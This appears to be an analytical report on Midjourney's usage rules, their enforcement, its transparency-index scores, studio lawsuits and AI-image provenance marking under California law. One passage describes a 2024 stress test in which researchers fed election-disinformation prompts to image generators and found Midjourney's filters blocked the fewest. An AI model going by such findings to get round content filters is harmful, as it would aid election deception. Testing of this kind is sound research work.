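Midjourney allows pictures of real people unless they "could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm". It also prohibits "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", which leaves it unclear whether political satire is allowed, since much of it is meant to offend. Users need permission from anyone shown in material they upload to the Editor, which alters pictures, or to the video model.

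The election rule is clearer. Users may not make images for political campaigns or to influence an election, which rules out both honest campaign posters and faked photographs of candidates. Other rules prohibit spreading misinformation, committing fraud and misleading people about where an image came from.

The guidelines' only rule about other people's work is that users may not repost it without permission. The terms prohibit using the service to violate copyrights or trademarks, with penalties up to a permanent ban. Neither document mentions film or cartoon characters, the subject of the studios' lawsuits.

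Users must be at least 13, or older in countries that set a higher minimum age for consenting to the use of personal data. A parent or guardian must accept the terms for users who are too young to accept them themselves.

Little of this has changed since the index team read the rules in 2025. The terms now say "Assets" and "prompts" instead of "images" and "text prompts", and warn that Midjourney blocks "some inputs" rather than "some text inputs". The new wording fits a company that also makes video. The May 2026 revision added a section on translations that users submit, according to ConductAtlas (2026). ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines* (2026) recorded no change to the guidelines between May and October 2026.

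An April 2024 copy of Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* still required content to be PG-13. Midjourney had probably changed the standard to "Safe For Work" by the time the index team collected its evidence, because the passages in the transparency report follow the layout of the current guidelines.

### How Midjourney enforces the rules

Midjourney automatically blocks some text and image inputs, and it warns that inputs it doesn't block may still break the rules. Users can report images, and moderators can then warn the person responsible, impose a time-out or block the account. The rules also cover private images, including those made in Stealth Mode, a paid feature that keeps a user's work out of public view. Even trying to break the rules with the Editor can lead to a ban without a refund.

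Midjourney's published rules show what it will probably punish, but it can also punish users for other conduct. It says it may act against users who violate the "spirit" of the guidelines, and its terms let it ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason".

The guidelines also acknowledge that prompts "occasionally" produce unsafe images by accident, and ask users to delete them. Midjourney does not disclose how often these accidents happen.

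Midjourney's terms set out a detailed procedure for copyright complaints. They list what a complaint must contain, provide for notice to the accused user and explain how that user can contest a removal. US copyright law encourages online services to have such a procedure. The terms contain nothing similar for someone banned over a violent or sexual image. Suspended users now have an appeal button, but the terms do not explain who decides an appeal or how long it takes.

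### Where the nine downstream points came from

Three of Midjourney's nine downstream points came from the index's five indicators on acceptable use policies. Midjourney earned them for stating who may use the model, which uses it prohibits and how it enforces its rules. It did not earn the two for enforcement statistics and regional differences. OpenAI and xAI also scored three out of five, while Anthropic scored all five. Midjourney was close to the mean of 69%, or about three and a half points.

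Stanford CRFM awarded the point for enforcement based on Midjourney's automatic blocking and its threat of bans. A line reserving the right to close accounts would not have been enough. Midjourney's guidelines also describe user reports and moderators' warnings, so the point seems well supported.

Midjourney earned two more points from the same documents. One was for the PG-13 sentence, which describes the kind of output the company wants from its model. The other was for its advice on sharing images, which counted as guidance on responsible use, although that indicator is meant for outside developers. The rules for users therefore account for five of the nine points.

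Midjourney earned another three points by explaining that people use the model on its website and on Discord. These were one each for the channels from which it collects usage data, its own products, and other companies' products. The third is a little odd, since the index defines an external product as one that another party built, and the image-making bot on Discord is Midjourney's own. But Midjourney prohibits third-party apps, with rare exceptions, so it has more or less answered the question. The ninth point was for having no outside developers.

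The scorers may have been too strict in giving Midjourney a zero on indicator 88, which covers a company's defenses against malicious prompts in its own products. They noted some filtering for video but found it unclear whether V7's image generation had any. But for the enforcement point, they had quoted Midjourney's statement that it blocks "some text and image inputs automatically". The notes for indicator 88 list prompt filtering as an example of a defense, so this statement arguably earns the point. The best argument for the zero is that Midjourney does not describe how its filter works.

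### What Midjourney leaves out

The largest gap is in enforcement. Midjourney publishes no figures on blocked prompts, warnings or bans, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless requests its filter rejects. It also gives no monthly user numbers, so even a count of bans would be hard to interpret.

Midjourney has no model behavior policy, which would state what the model will, may or will not produce. Its guidelines apply to users, who can break them without the filter stopping them. If a designer's prompt for a medical illustration fails, the designer cannot look up whether the subject is prohibited or the filter blocked it by mistake.

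Midjourney could easily have satisfied the regional indicator, which only requires a company to give examples of how its rules differ between places or state that they don't. Its minimum age varies by country, but the company names no countries and does not say whether its content rules also vary.

Anyone can report an image, but to earn the point on misuse, a company must also state how quickly it responds and whether it publishes the results. Midjourney states neither, and it has no published procedure for security incidents.

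Midjourney does not promise outside researchers protection from legal action. Its terms ban automated tools and reverse engineering, and allow each person only one account. Anyone who wanted to test V7's filters on several thousand prompts would have to enter them by hand, and could lose their account for running the test. These restrictions may have good commercial reasons, but they make independent testing harder, and Midjourney publishes no tests of its own.

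Midjourney had a data deletion policy in 2025, but the scorers withheld the point because it was unclear how deletions affect the model. A company can earn the point by stating, for example, that it removes deleted data before training its next major version.

In its *Data Deletion and Privacy FAQ* (2026), updated on September 3, Midjourney promises to delete an account and its data within 30 days and gives users seven days to change their minds. The FAQ still doesn't address training sets or finished models. Deleting an account also doesn't end Midjourney's right to reuse what the user made, because the copyright licence in the terms continues after the contract ends.

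People who have never used Midjourney are worse off, because the FAQ offers deletion only to those who "use or have used" the service. That excludes an illustrator whose pictures Midjourney collected from the web. Midjourney's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force when the team did its scoring, recognised Europeans' right to object to the use of their personal data, but it sent those who wanted to exercise that right to the page for deleting a Midjourney account. ConductAtlas recorded that Midjourney replaced the policy on September 3, 2026.

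### Strict rules and well-documented rules

The index scores only disclosure, so a company that lets anyone use its model can still earn the point on permitted users. xAI matched Midjourney's three out of five for acceptable use, even though it launched an image generator in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode for sexualized pictures, which Midjourney's guidelines would prohibit. The index assessed xAI on a language model, however, rather than on the image generator.

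The table compares Midjourney's current rules with the policies three other image generation providers had in force at the end of 2025: OpenAI's usage policies, Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and Adobe's guidelines for users of generative AI. The last column describes the provenance data each company had introduced by late 2026.

| Company | Sexual images | Real people | Elections and deception | Provenance data |
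|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | No nudity or sexualized imagery | No images that could harass, defame or harm | No campaign images or attempts to influence elections; no deception | Hidden ID tag and public checker |
| OpenAI | No sexual violence or non-consensual intimate images | No use of a likeness without consent where viewers might think it authentic | No campaigning or election interference; no fraud | Signed metadata, hidden watermark and public checker |
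| Google | No explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification | No impersonation intended to deceive | No misleading claims about democratic processes intended to deceive | Hidden watermark, with a checker in the Gemini app |
| Adobe | No pornography or explicit nudity | No violation of privacy or other rights | No deceptive content that could cause real-world harm | Signed metadata, attached automatically |

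Midjourney's written rules are among the strictest on nudity and, along with OpenAI's, on politics. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, while Midjourney's guidelines contain no such exceptions. Midjourney's minimum age of 13 is common, and OpenAI and xAI also use it.

OpenAI discloses more about enforcement than Midjourney does. It tells users in its terms that they can appeal a suspension, and it publishes how many reports it makes to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation. Those counts cover only one kind of violation, but they show that a company can release figures without explaining how its filters work.

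### Do the rules hold in practice?

The best-known test of Midjourney's filters predates V7 by a year. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns for tighter control of online platforms, published *Fake Image Factories*. The group's researchers wrote 40 prompts for misleading pictures about that year's US presidential election and tried each on four image generators. The tools produced usable election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests, and Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65% of its 40 tests.

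That is 26 images from 40 prompts, too small a sample to give a precise rate. The researchers also chose prompts likely to expose a problem, so the figure does not show how often ordinary users made such pictures. But they gave all four tools the same prompts, and Midjourney's filters blocked the fewest. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that Midjourney had started blocking requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Midjourney has since changed its models and filters, so the result does not show how V7 would perform.

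Disney and Universal argue in their complaint that Midjourney already uses technical measures against violence and nudity, and could do the same for their characters. Warner Bros. alleges that Midjourney stopped users from making videos out of infringing images, then lifted the restriction. Midjourney responds that its terms prohibit infringement and that people can have lawful reasons to depict a famous character, such as fan art or criticism.

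If the studios are right, Midjourney enforces its rules selectively, using filters to block nudity but leaving copyright largely to users and complaints. The rules fit that reading, since Midjourney mentions automatic blocking in the same clause as adult content and gore. However, software can recognise a nude figure more easily than an infringement, which can depend on how someone uses the picture. Neither side gives a measured failure rate for the existing filters.

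### Marking images as AI-made

Midjourney scored zero on indicator 91, which measures whether a company has disclosed a way to detect its model's output. The zero was harsh, because in 2023 IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, announced that Midjourney would label its images as AI-generated in the descriptive information (metadata) stored in each file. By early 2026 its files carried that label, but it had no cryptographic signature, so anyone could alter it. The scorers cited only the terms of service and may have missed the announcement.

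California has since begun to require this kind of marking. The state's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, and at first applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. *California AI Transparency Act Operative* (2026), a TechTimes article published that day, reported that Midjourney had neither signed credentials nor any known watermark and appeared not to comply. The article had to presume that the law applied, because Midjourney does not publish its user numbers.

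About two weeks later, Midjourney had a public checker for identifying its images. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) first shows the company's page about the checker on August 18. According to Midjourney's *Content Authenticity*, every image the company delivers contains a small hidden ID tag. Anyone can upload a picture without an account. The checker then looks for the tag and tests whether it points to a real Midjourney image. A forged tag, or one copied from another picture, fails the test. This disclosure would almost certainly earn the point for indicator 91 today.

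Midjourney warns that screenshots, edits and most social media sites remove the tag, so a negative result does not show that an image was made without Midjourney. The checker is therefore least useful for images already circulating online, which are the ones people are most likely to want to check.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI combines signed metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard, with SynthID, a watermark hidden in the pixels, according to its *Advancing content provenance*. The watermark can survive many changes that would erase the metadata. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains how users can ask its chatbot to look for the same watermark. Adobe began adding C2PA metadata automatically across its main applications in August 2026, according to its *Generative AI content transparency* (2026).

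California amended its law on September 30, with immediate effect. The new text, published by CalMatters (2026), removes the user threshold, so Midjourney's size no longer matters. Where technically feasible, a company must put a hidden disclosure in each image that:

- gives the company's name, the system and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link;
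- records whether the system created the image or altered it;
- works with the company's checker and with recognised industry standards;
- is permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove".

Midjourney's tag may satisfy much of this, since an identifier can link to the other details. The last requirement is the hardest for the tag to meet, because a screenshot removes it. Midjourney could argue that nothing more durable is feasible, but that would be hard to defend given OpenAI's and Google's watermarks.

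The checker may also fall short of the law, which requires it to accept web links as well as uploads and to let other software use it through an API or similar technology. Midjourney describes only uploads, with a daily limit. As the law stood in August, the state could seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must also check the content they carry for provenance data and show users what they find.
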